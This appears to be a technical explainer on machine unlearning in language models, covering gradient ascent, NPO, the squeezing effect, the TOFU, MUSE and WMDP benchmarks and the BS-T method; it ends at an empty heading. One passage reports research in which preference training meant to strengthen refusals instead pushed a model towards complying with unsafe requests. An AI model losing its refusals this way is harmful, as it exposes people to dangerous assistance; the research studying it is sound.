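# Using a language model's own confident outputs as targets for unlearning: methods, results and risks to retained abilities

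## Unlearning in language models and targets taken from the model's own output

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer produces specified content, without retraining it from scratch. Computer scientists first worked on it because of privacy law. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a person can require a company to erase their personal data, but a model that memorised the data may still reproduce it after the company deletes the file. For large language models, unwanted content now also includes copyrighted books, news articles, and knowledge that could aid a biological or cyber attack.

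Most unlearning methods start from a list of questions and answers and train the model to make those answers less likely. But a model can state one fact in many ways, and making one wording less likely may leave the others unchanged or even make them more likely. Several research groups therefore also train on text that the model itself produces. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suppresses the listed answers together with the words and answers that the model would otherwise produce most confidently. Other methods instead train the model towards a selected part of its output. All of these methods risk damaging the model's grammar, general knowledge and other useful abilities, because its output also reflects those abilities and training against that output can weaken them.

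### Logits, softmax and the likelihood of an answer

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the part of the answer written so far, $y^{<i}$, it computes one real number for each token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities for the next token:

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y^{<i}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}}$$

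Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model can output only three tokens, "English", "Chinese" and "Taiwanese", with logits 4, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If training cuts the logit of "English" to 0 and leaves the other two unchanged, the probabilities become about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. "Chinese" is now about six times as likely as before, even though nobody trained the model to output it, because the probability removed from "English" is redistributed to the other tokens. Li and colleagues call this shift the squeezing effect when it favours answers that were already likely under the model.

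Sampling with a temperature $\tau$ means dividing every logit by $\tau$ before the softmax, which sharpens the distribution when $\tau$ is below 1 and flattens it when $\tau$ is above 1. With the original three logits, the probability of "English" is 0.84 at $\tau = 1$, 0.98 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 0.63 at $\tau = 2$.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so training works with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

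$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y^i \mid x, y^{<i})$$

The log-likelihood of an answer is zero if the model is certain to give it and negative otherwise. Long answers have low likelihoods even when each token is likely. For example, ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.35. Training normally uses teacher forcing, which means the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the dataset answer, even if it would have written something different. An update on a dataset answer therefore only trains predictions that follow that answer's wording.

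### What the model should be like afterwards

An unlearning task comes with a forget set, the examples whose content should be removed, and usually a retain set, the examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Unlearned models are usually compared with a retrained model, one trained without the forget set. *SoK*, a survey by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the task as bringing the unlearned model's output distribution as close as possible to the retrained model's. Exact unlearning is stricter. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), defines it as equality between the two models' parameter distributions, over all the randomness in training, so matching outputs on a finite set of prompts does not establish it.

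Retraining a large model for every deletion request takes far too much compute, so researchers use approximate methods. To test these methods, they fine-tune a pretrained model on a small dataset, then fine-tune the original pretrained model again without the forget set. This second model serves as the retrained model for comparison.

A model retrained without the data to be forgotten still guesses when asked about a novelist absent from its training data, and some of its guesses are right. Li and colleagues set a somewhat different goal from matching this retrained model. They aim for low likelihood on the listed answers and their rephrasings, and an output distribution close to the original model's on every other input. The two goals conflict when the true answer is also a natural guess. For example, a model trained on nothing about an author may still reply that she writes in English,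 and a method that drives the probability of this reply to zero suppresses it more than retraining would.

Ren and colleagues also distinguish between methods meant to remove knowledge from the parameters and methods that only suppress it in the output. They argue that deletion law may require removal, while suppression may be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. Most of the scores below measure only behaviour, so they cannot show whether knowledge was removed or suppressed.

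### Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO

Ordinary training raises the log-likelihood of the answers in a dataset. Gradient ascent (GA) turns the sign around and minimises that log-likelihood over the forget set $D_f$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Training a model to lower an answer's log-likelihood has no natural stopping point, because the log-likelihood falls without limit as the answer's probability approaches zero. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) showed that in a simple classifier, an example that has already been unlearned still contributes a gradient of constant size, so the parameters keep drifting at a steady rate. In a language model, they saw utility drop quickly to zero and the output turn to gibberish, which they named catastrophic collapse.

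Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set $D_r$, to hold on to the abilities that gradient ascent damages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_r}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. This helps, but the forget term still has no lower bound, and Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that it tends to dominate the updates.

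Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget term itself, so that the push weakens once an answer has become much less likely than it was in the original model, whose parameters are $\theta_o$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_o}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps the rejected answer and drops the preferred one. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight:

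$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta}+\pi_{\theta_o}(y\mid x)^{\beta}}$$

At the start, the two models are identical and $W$ equals 1. Once an answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $W$ is about 0.02 if $\beta$ is 1, but still 0.77 if $\beta$ is 0.1, a common setting. As $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a logistic-regression model, the parameters' drift grows logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, but linearly under gradient ascent.

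*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared the gentler objective with gradient ascent and found that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly. Both objectives penalize only the listed answer.

Three other methods turn up as comparisons in the experiments:

- **RMU** (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal activations: as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, training pushes the activations of forget-set tokens towards a fixed random vector and holds those of retain-set tokens near their original values.
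- **SimNPO**, from Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, drops NPO's comparison with the original model, which in their analysis wastes effort on examples that were easy to forget anyway.
- **WGA** (weighted gradient ascent), which *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* introduced, multiplies each token's term by a power of that token's current probability, so that tokens already forgotten count for little.

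### Three benchmarks and how to read their scores

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark for which GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Because these authors are invented, whatever a model knows about them comes from this dataset. Researchers first train a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them (1%, 5% or 10%). To show how far the damage spreads, the benchmark also includes questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts.

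Maini and colleagues measured three things: the probability of the correct answer; ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap in wording between the model's answer and the reference; and the Truth Ratio. The last divides the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrase of the right one, with an adjustment for length:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average over wrong answers } \hat a \text{ of } P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

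where $q$ is the question and $\tilde a$ the paraphrase. A low value on a forget question means that the model still prefers the truth. Forget Quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the Truth Ratios of the unlearned model with those of the retrained one. High is good, and Zhang and colleagues take anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Model Utility combines nine measurements on the remaining questions by a harmonic mean, so that one very bad number drags the whole score down.

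Li and colleagues report a newer set of scores on TOFU. Despite its name, their Memorization score is *higher* when the model has forgotten more. It is the harmonic mean of four inverted measures: how easily the model completes an answer from its opening, how many of the answer's tokens it predicts exactly, the probability it assigns to a paraphrase, and how strongly its probabilities favour the truth. Their Utility score combines Model Utility with a fluency measure that penalises gibberish, and the aggregate score is the harmonic mean of Memorization and Utility.

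*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning on two sets of real text: BBC news articles published after August 2023 and the Harry Potter books. For the books, the retain set is a fan encyclopedia about the same stories. VerbMem gives the model the opening of a passage and measures how closely its continuation matches the original. KnowMem scores its answers to questions about the content. Both scores should fall on the forget set, while KnowMem on the retain set, labelled UtilPres, should stay high. A privacy score, PrivLeak, is based on whether an outsider can detect that the forget set was once in the training data. Its ideal value is zero, and a method can miss in either direction, because an abnormally bad fit to the forgotten text reveals the deletion just as a good fit does. *MUSE* tested eight methods and found only one that avoided severe leakage.

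WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests whole areas of knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry that lie close to hazardous knowledge without containing the most sensitive parts. One version of the paper lists 4,157 questions, while the *LLM Beliefs* paper gives the count as 3,668. Blind guessing scores 25%, so accuracy should fall to about that level after unlearning. The companion test for retention is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, where accuracy should hold.

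The table gives the values that Li and colleagues report for the original and retrained models, rounded to two decimal places. The TOFU values are for the 10% split and Llama 3.2 1B, a model with one billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Score | Good direction | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Memorization | higher | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| TOFU | Utility | higher | 0.71 | 0.71 |
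| MUSE news | VerbMem | lower | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| MUSE news | KnowMem | lower | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| MUSE news | UtilPres | higher | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| MUSE books | VerbMem | lower | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| MUSE books | KnowMem | lower | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| MUSE books | UtilPres | higher | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| WMDP | Biosecurity accuracy | down to 0.25 | 0.64 | none |
| WMDP | Cybersecurity accuracy | down to 0.25 | 0.45 | none |
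| WMDP | MMLU accuracy | higher | 0.58 | none |

The last column gives the retrained model's score, the standard for judging each method. On the Harry Potter questions the retrained model scores 0.30, so a method that scores 0.00 has gone far below the standard. It may have suppressed the topic altogether or broken the model. WMDP has no retrained model, and it is hard to see how one could be made because, as Xu and colleagues observe, a fact or capability may come from training records that nobody can identify.

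### Self-generated targets

A forget target is a token or text that the training objective pushes the model away from. In the methods above, every forget target comes from a dataset. A self-generated target comes from the model's own predictions or sampled answers, and the model may be trained either to avoid it or to imitate it. Xu and colleagues, reviewing the field up to August 2026, list how targets are constructed among the factors that affect reported outcomes.

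One TOFU question shows the options. It asks in which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books.

The dataset lists the answer as "Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience." Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of only this sentence.

A target can be as small as one likely next token. At the first position, the listed token begins the name "Hsiao", but "She" would also fit, and a model may give it a fair share of the probability. Later, after "writes her books in", the listed token is "English" and a plausible alternative is "Chinese". A method can read such alternatives directly from the softmax, without extra sampling, and lower their probability too. Because of teacher forcing, however, it only finds alternatives that follow the listed wording. Of the two examples, "She" begins a rephrasing that reveals the fact,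 while "Chinese" would make a false statement about the author. The model must still be able to use both words elsewhere.

A whole sampled answer can serve as a complete alternative to the listed answer. For example, Li and colleagues recorded the reply "She mainly writes in English" from a model that had already gone through NPO. Using this sentence as an unlearning target lowers the probability of "English" after "She mainly writes in", a context that the listed answer never supplies. It also lowers the probability of the other words in the sentence, including those that follow from ordinary English grammar.

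Methods use the model's own output in different ways. The bootstrapping methods of Li and colleagues, BS-T for tokens and BS-S for sequences, train the model away from this output, usually along with the listed answers. Reveal-and-Release, which prompts the model for its own forget data, and Exclusive Unlearning, which treats the model's general output as forget data, also train the model away from its own output. This can directly damage retained abilities, so the text needs to be chosen carefully.

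The opposite approach trains the model *towards* selected outputs. It samples several answers, keeps those that meet some criterion and trains on them in the ordinary way, so that the unwanted answer loses probability to the selected ones. Partial Model Collapse works along these lines. The loss for a selected answer $\hat y$ is $-\log \pi_\theta(\hat y \mid x)$, which cannot fall below zero, so this approach avoids the unbounded optimization of gradient ascent. However, the model also learns whatever patterns the selected answers share.

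A method can also reward or correct outputs as the model produces them. With rewards, a scoring rule rates each sampled answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. With correction, a second set of predictions provides the target for each token. The sampled text provides the contexts in which the model learns, while the signal for what to do in them comes from outside that text.

All three uses require a choice of when to sample answers from the model. Sampling can be off-policy or on-policy, terms from reinforcement learning, where a "policy" is the rule a system uses to pick its actions. A language model's policy is its distribution over answers. Off-policy sampling draws the answers once, before training, and keeps them fixed. This takes little compute and lets a person read the targets beforehand, but the set becomes outdated as the model changes. After some hundreds of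 updates, the model may favour a rephrasing that was rare at the start. On-policy sampling repeatedly draws new answers from the model as it changes. This can catch the new rephrasing, but it requires generating text throughout training, and if the model's output has begun to degrade, the new targets will be degraded too. BS-S can use either method.

On-policy sampling has one more property, which follows from the fact that probabilities sum to one. Averaged over answers drawn from the model's own distribution at temperature 1, the gradient of the log-likelihood vanishes:

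$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If training treats fresh, unfiltered samples as fixed text and uses the plain log-likelihood, the average gradient is zero, whether the aim is to raise or lower the samples' likelihood. For the average update to have a direction, the targets must differ from plain samples in some way. This difference can come from a low temperature, which favours the model's most confident answers, from a selection rule or a reward, or from using samples drawn from an earlier version of the model.

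## Where probability goes when only the listed answer is suppressed

When training makes the listed answer less likely, other answers gain the probability that it loses. Li and colleagues found that after NPO, the answer that replaces it often states the same fact in other words. They call this spurious unlearning, where the model appears to have forgotten according to automatic scores, but its answers show that it hasn't. They attribute this to the squeezing effect. Part of that explanation follows from the softmax formula alone, and a calculation for a single token shows how much.

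### One step of gradient ascent

Take one position in an answer and suppose that training can adjust each logit separately. Let $y$ be the target token and $p_v$ the current probability of token $v$. Since $\log p_y = z_y - \log\sum_u e^{z_u}$, the derivative of the target's log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_v} = \mathbb{1}[v=y] - p_v$$

where $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the target and 0 for every other token. Gradient ascent moves each logit against this derivative, with a learning rate $\eta$:

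$$\Delta z_y = -\eta(1-p_y), \qquad \Delta z_v = +\eta\,p_v \quad (v\neq y)$$

The target's logit falls, and every other logit rises in proportion to the probability that its token already has. (The appendix of the *LLM Beliefs* paper prints this gradient with the opposite sign, which belongs to ordinary training and would raise the target.)

Suppose five tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.02, and the first is the target. Their logits change by −0.40, +0.25, +0.10, +0.03 and +0.02, each times $\eta$. With $\eta = 1$, a large step chosen to make the pattern visible, four steps in a row give these probabilities:

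| Steps taken | Target | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.363 | 0.125 | 0.035 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.144 | 0.037 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.716 | 0.132 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.857 | 0.088 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

In the first step, token B's probability grows by 45% and token E's by 15%. If the softmax had only redistributed the target's lost probability in proportion to the alternatives' existing probabilities, each would have grown by 36%. B grows more than that because its logit increases more.

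Later, tokens C, D and E start to lose probability too, although their logits are still rising. For small steps, the change in an alternative's log-probability is

$$\Delta \log p_v \approx \eta\Big(p_v + p_y(1-p_y) - \sum_{u\neq y} p_u^2\Big)$$

Only the first term differs between alternatives. While the target is still likely, the second term is larger than the third in this example, so every alternative gains probability. Once one alternative dominates, its squared probability makes the third term large, and only tokens that are already likely gain. After three steps in the example, a token needs a probability above about 0.44 to gain, and only token B meets this condition.

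*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) introduced the name "squeezing effect" in a study of how one training update changes a model's other predictions. It proved the effect for logistic regression, a model with one trainable layer followed by a softmax. The logits of this model change as above, except that $\eta$ is multiplied by the squared length of the input's feature vector. Pushing down one label always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely alternative. The other labels lose more probability when the distribution is sharply peaked and when the suppressed label was already unlikely.

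In the five-token example, the effect of a step depends on the target's starting probability. If the target is token E, with a probability of 0.02, one step raises the leading token from 0.60 to 0.70 and lowers all the others, including B to 0.21 and C to 0.07. Because E started at only 0.02, most of the leading token's gain comes from tokens that were not targeted. Unlearning usually starts with a memorised answer that has a high probability, so this greater suppression of other tokens arises only as unlearning succeeds and that probability falls.

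NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent, multiplied by the weight $W$, which shrinks as the listed answer's probability falls below its original value. In the example, NPO would slow down at about the point where token B becomes the most likely token, whereas gradient ascent would keep going.

### Collapse after gradient ascent and rephrasing after NPO

Li and colleagues illustrate two failures using Llama 3.2 1B on the 10% split of TOFU. They use greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and report Probability, ROUGE-L and an inverted Truth Ratio, all of which should fall as the model forgets.

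One question asks for the professions of the invented author Takashi Nakamura's parents, who were a mechanic and a florist. After gradient ascent, the model answered by repeating the word "always" until the output ended. All three scores were 0.00, which counts as a perfect result, but gradient ascent had removed the professions by breaking the model. The larger Llama 3.1 8B did the same on questions unrelated to the forget set, such as which city the Acropolis is in.

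Perplexity, a common measure of fluency based on how predictable a text is, can also miss this kind of collapse. Lower perplexity normally counts as better. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original Llama 2 7B scored 8.60 on the forget questions in KnowUnDo, a privacy benchmark. After gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, the score fell to 1.33, because endless repetition is easy to predict. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the same output at 1.01 on a scale from 1 to 5.

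NPO failed in a way that is harder to notice. Asked in which language Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes, the model replied "She mainly writes in English." Yet the probability of the listed answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, ROUGE-L from 1.00 to 0.20 and the inverted Truth Ratio from 0.63 to 0.34. ROUGE-L was low because the reply shares only three words with the listed answer ("writes", "in" and "English", in the same order), which is about fifteen words long. ROUGE-L gives "English" the same weight as "in", although only "English" reveals the fact the model was meant to forget.

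The further examples from the 8B model vary a lot in how clearly they show leakage rather than a lucky guess. The most convincing concerns a book by the invented author Xin Lee Williams. NPO's answer still contained the exact title, "The Village That Vanished", which a model is very unlikely to have guessed, with a Probability of 0.17 and a ROUGE-L of 0.36. The question in a much weaker example is how a childhood in Taipei inspired Wei-Jun Chen's work on sustainability. The listed answer is about urbanisation and its damage to the environment. NPO's model mentioned Taipei's "lush greenery" instead, and most of what remained was already in the question. Li and colleagues count this as retained knowledge, but the specific detail was gone.

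### Which answers gained probability on TOFU

Single examples can't show how common rephrasing is, so Li and colleagues ran two experiments on the same 10% split. In the first, they collected alternative answers from the original model by beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable. They ranked these answers by probability and divided them into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. They then used a language model to judge how close each answer was in meaning to the listed one, and did the same for answers from the NPO model and the retrained model.

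The top band was closest in meaning to the listed answers, followed closely by NPO's answers and then the middle band. NPO's answers were also considerably closer than the retrained model's. Lucky guesses cannot explain this difference, because the retrained model guesses too.

The second experiment tracked the log-probability of each band during training. Under both methods, the top band became more likely at first while the listed answer became less likely. The top band's probability stayed high under NPO but later collapsed under gradient ascent, along with the rest of the model.

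The rise and the later divergence fit the one-token calculation, in which likely alternatives gain the most probability and NPO slows down before it pushes them down again. But the calculation doesn't reproduce gradient ascent's collapse. With free logits, token B would take over, and answers to questions about the Acropolis wouldn't change. Collapse across unrelated questions requires shared parameters, through which updates on the forget set also change the answers to other questions.

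Beam search looks for probable answers, so even answers in the bottom band are probable compared with nearly everything else the model could write. The original model had also been fine-tuned on the listed answers until it could reproduce them, so its most likely alternatives will often be the listed answer with a word or two changed. This makes the link between likelihood and similarity especially strong on TOFU. The link may be weaker for knowledge that a model has learned from thousands of different documents.

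### A contradiction in the judge's instructions

The first experiment depends on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the question, the listed answer and the generated answer, and had to rate the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 5. The prompt printed by Li and colleagues defines this scale in two incompatible ways. It first describes the task as assessing unlearning and labels the scale "0=fail, 5=success, higher is better", but the next line reads "0 means completely different meaning, 5 means identical meaning". A model that repeats the listed answer word for word has failed to unlearn it, so it should get 0 by the first definition and 5 by the second.

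In Li and colleagues' figures, a high "Similarity" score means that the answer is *different* from the original. In the slides for their conference talk, they describe the score as "higher the better" and note beside the band results that a lower score means more similar answers.

That settles how they read the scores, but not how Gemini assigned them. Gemini may have followed the first definition throughout, or they may have reversed the scores afterwards, though the paper describes no such step. If Gemini had followed the second definition and nobody had reversed the scores, the original model's most likely alternatives would be the ones least like the answers it had memorised. This is hard to believe, so the reported order is probably right. It is harder to rule out that Gemini switched between the definitions from one answer to the next, which would move the averages towards the middle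 and make the gaps between the groups unreliable.

Li and colleagues use the same judge to compare BS-T and BS-S with earlier methods, so the same doubt applies to that comparison. The second experiment is less open to this doubt because log-probabilities come directly from the model and need no judge. It shows that the answers in the top band gained probability, but checking whether those answers are paraphrases still requires Gemini's ratings or reading the answers.

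A similarity rating also doesn't measure whether an output reads naturally, which matters in unlearning. An output that only repeats "always" would count as a success because it differs completely from the listed answer, so Li and colleagues added a separate rating for naturalness. The prompt for the naturalness rating doesn't have the contradiction found in the similarity prompt.

### Why the alternatives might be paraphrases

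Li and colleagues conjecture that the softmax moves probability towards answers that were already likely, and that these answers tend to resemble the original in meaning. The first part follows mathematically, at least with free logits. The second is a claim about what language models learn. The softmax calculation doesn't depend on meaning, so token B in the five-token example gains the most probability whether it begins a paraphrase, a false statement or a refusal.

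The effect of squeezing depends on where in the sentence it happens. Shifting probability from "English" to "Chinese", at the word that carries the fact, removes the fact, but shifting it from "Hsiao" to "She", at an earlier word, can bring the fact back in a different wording. Suppose that training on the listed wording raises the probability of "She" as the first word from 0.05 to 0.50 and leaves the probability of "mainly writes in English" after it unchanged. The whole sentence "She mainly writes in English" is then ten times as likely, even though nothing has strengthened the connection between the author and English.

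This last condition is where the free-logit calculation becomes unreliable. In a real model, an update that lowers one answer also changes the logits for similar answers, because they depend on the same parameters. Ren and Sutherland express this as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o) \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(\chi_o)\,\mathcal{K}(\chi_o,\chi_u)\,\mathcal{G}(\chi_u)$$

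Here $\chi_u$ is the prompt and answer used in the update, and $\chi_o$ is the prompt and answer whose probability we track. $\mathcal{G}$ is the push the loss gives to the logits, $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly an update on one text carries over to the other, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the softmax normalisation. The five-token example leaves out $\mathcal{K}$. If a paraphrase is close to the listed answer in the model's internal representation, $\mathcal{K}$ is large, and suppressing that answer also pushes the paraphrase down.

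Ren and Sutherland, who named the squeezing effect, observed this downward pull in their experiments. They trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with direct preference optimization (DPO) on 5,000 examples, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and tracked many other answers to 500 of the prompts. The probability of the rejected answer fell fastest. Its rephrasings also lost probability, but more slowly, and rephrasings of the preferred answer lost probability as well. The text made up of the model's most likely token at each position gained probability, with its log-probability rising from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the training data).

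This doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because the starting conditions differ. The rejected answers in the DPO experiments came from a fixed dataset and were mostly unlikely under the model, and in that case the softmax lowers nearly everything except the most likely output. A listed answer on TOFU starts out as the most likely output, and its likeliest rephrasings come next. Ren and Sutherland also tested the effect of the starting point by first training the model on both the preferred and the rejected answers, which made the rejected ones likely, and then running DPO as before. The other answers now lost probability more slowly, and the model's most likely text lost probability at the start instead of gaining it. After four epochs of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of the model without the extra preparation in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did in 60%.

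DPO can also move probability to an answer with the opposite meaning. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely even as the training loss falls. When they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. For more than 70% of the prompts, both the preferred and the rejected answer were refusals, and making one refusal less likely moved probability to compliance. The refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

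Softmax squeezing can't explain the one-word case. DPO raises the difference between two log-probabilities, and when both answers are single tokens in the same position, the normalising term cancels. If each logit could be adjusted independently, the logit of "Yes" wouldn't move. Razin and colleagues attribute its gain to the unembedding vectors, the rows of the final layer that turn the model's internal state into one logit per token. A third token gains when its vector points the same way as the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the preferred and rejected words are similar, their shared meaning largely cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated or opposite meaning.

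Gradient ascent has no preferred answer, so both mechanisms are at work. Under the simplifying assumption that Razin and colleagues use, which treats the internal state $h$ as directly trainable along with the unembedding vectors $W_v$, a short calculation gives the logit change for a token other than the target:

$$\Delta z_v \approx \eta\Big(\lVert h\rVert^2\,p_v - \big\langle W_v,\; W_y - \textstyle\sum_u p_u W_u\big\rangle\Big)$$

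The first term comes from the free-logit calculation and favours tokens that are already likely. The second lowers tokens whose vectors resemble the target's, measured from the average of the model's current predictions. A close synonym of the target may have both a high probability and a similar vector, so the first term favours it while the second lowers it, and the formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. For whole answers, Razin and colleagues say it is difficult to describe which kinds of response will gain probability, and they leave the question to future research.

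In unlearned models, too, the probability sometimes moves to a likely alternative and sometimes scatters over random tokens. In *ReLearn*, Xu and colleagues compared the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning on KnowUnDo. Llama 2 had spread its probability over several candidates, and NPO moved the second-ranked token into first place, where it could still lead to a sensitive answer. Gradient ascent went further and scattered the probability over random tokens. Gemma had put nearly all its probability on a single token, so it had no likely paraphrase for the probability to move to, and suppressing that token left a more even spread over random ones.

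Later research uses the term "squeezing effect" more loosely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends Ren and Sutherland's analysis and lists machine unlearning as one setting where such negative updates occur. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as the same fall in the probability of preferred answers, and traces it to errors that grow quickly in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Neither definition refers to paraphrases, which only Li and colleagues introduce.

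A more direct test of their conjecture would compare pairs of answers that are equally likely under the original model, one a paraphrase of the listed answer and the other a fluent answer with different content. If both gain the same probability during unlearning, the softmax and the original probabilities are enough to explain the result. If the paraphrase gains less, suppressing the listed answer also partly suppresses the paraphrase through shared parameters. The likelihood bands can't separate these cases because the most likely answers in them are also the most similar to the listed one. A method that chooses forget targets by likelihood alone will suppress the paraphrases on TOFU, but it will also suppress likely answers that have nothing to do with the secret.

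## Suppressing the model's likely next words: the token-level method BS-T

BS-T, short for bootstrapping-token, adds the model's most likely next tokens to the forget target at each position of a listed answer. It chooses these tokens by likelihood alone, and aims to prevent probability that leaves the listed token from moving to a close alternative. Li and colleagues found that likely alternatives did lose probability during training. This result is hard to reconcile with their printed loss, which in most situations has almost the same effect as gradient ascent with a smaller step.

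### The algorithm

Take the question about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language and the listed answer up to "typically writes her books in", where the next listed token is "English". BS-T then does the following:

1. It takes the $k$ most likely tokens, a set $\mathcal{H}$. With $k = 3$ these might be "English", "Chinese" and "Taiwanese".
2. It divides their probabilities by their total, $P$, so that they add up to one. This gives a distribution $q$, with $q_v = p_v/P$ inside the set and zero outside it.
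3. It freezes $q$, which means that the gradient calculation treats these numbers as constants.
4. It mixes $q$ with the listed token $y$, giving $q$ a weight of $\lambda$ and the listed token a weight of $1-\lambda$.
5. It lowers the log-probability of this mixture.

Writing $e_y$ for the distribution that puts all its probability on the listed token, the mixture at position $i$ and the loss are

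$$t^i = \lambda\,q^i + (1-\lambda)\,e_{y^i}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BS-T}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\sum_v t^i_v \log \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y^{<i})\right]$$

With $\lambda = 0$, BS-T reduces to gradient ascent. The full algorithm can also include a retain loss. Li and colleagues show their tuning for one setting, where they chose $\lambda = 0.2$ and $k = 10$.

BS-T recomputes $\mathcal{H}$ at every update, so a token that becomes likely halfway through training enters the set.

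### The same mixture in ordinary training

The idea of mixing a label with the model's own prediction comes from research on unreliable labels. In *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) trained image classifiers on data with some wrong or missing labels. They replaced each label with a weighted average of the label and the classifier's current prediction. As the classifier improves, its predictions become more reliable and can partly offset a wrong label. The "soft" version of the method uses all the predicted probabilities, while the "hard" version uses only the most likely class.

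The name "bootstrapping" comes partly from David Yarowsky's 1995 research on telling apart the senses of a word. Yarowsky's program started from a few labelled sentences, classified unlabelled ones, and learned new rules from its own classifications.

BS-T uses the soft mixture from Reed and colleagues but lowers its log-probability, whereas they raise it. Li and colleagues draw the same contrast with self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own predictions.

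Self-distillation can also be used for unlearning by training the model towards its own prediction, rather than away from it, if the prediction is edited first. In *Unilogit*, Vasilev, Herold and colleagues build the training target from the current model's output by changing the listed token's logit so that its probability equals one divided by the vocabulary size.

Reed and colleagues point out that soft bootstrapping is equivalent to ordinary training plus a penalty on entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Their method therefore makes the classifier more confident. This equivalence holds only if the gradient also passes through the prediction inside the mixture. If BS-T allowed that, and $q$ covered the whole vocabulary, its extra term would be $\lambda\sum_v p_v\log p_v$. Minimising this term would spread the probability more evenly and make it harder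 for any single alternative to take over, but BS-T loses this effect because it freezes $q$.

### One step of BS-T

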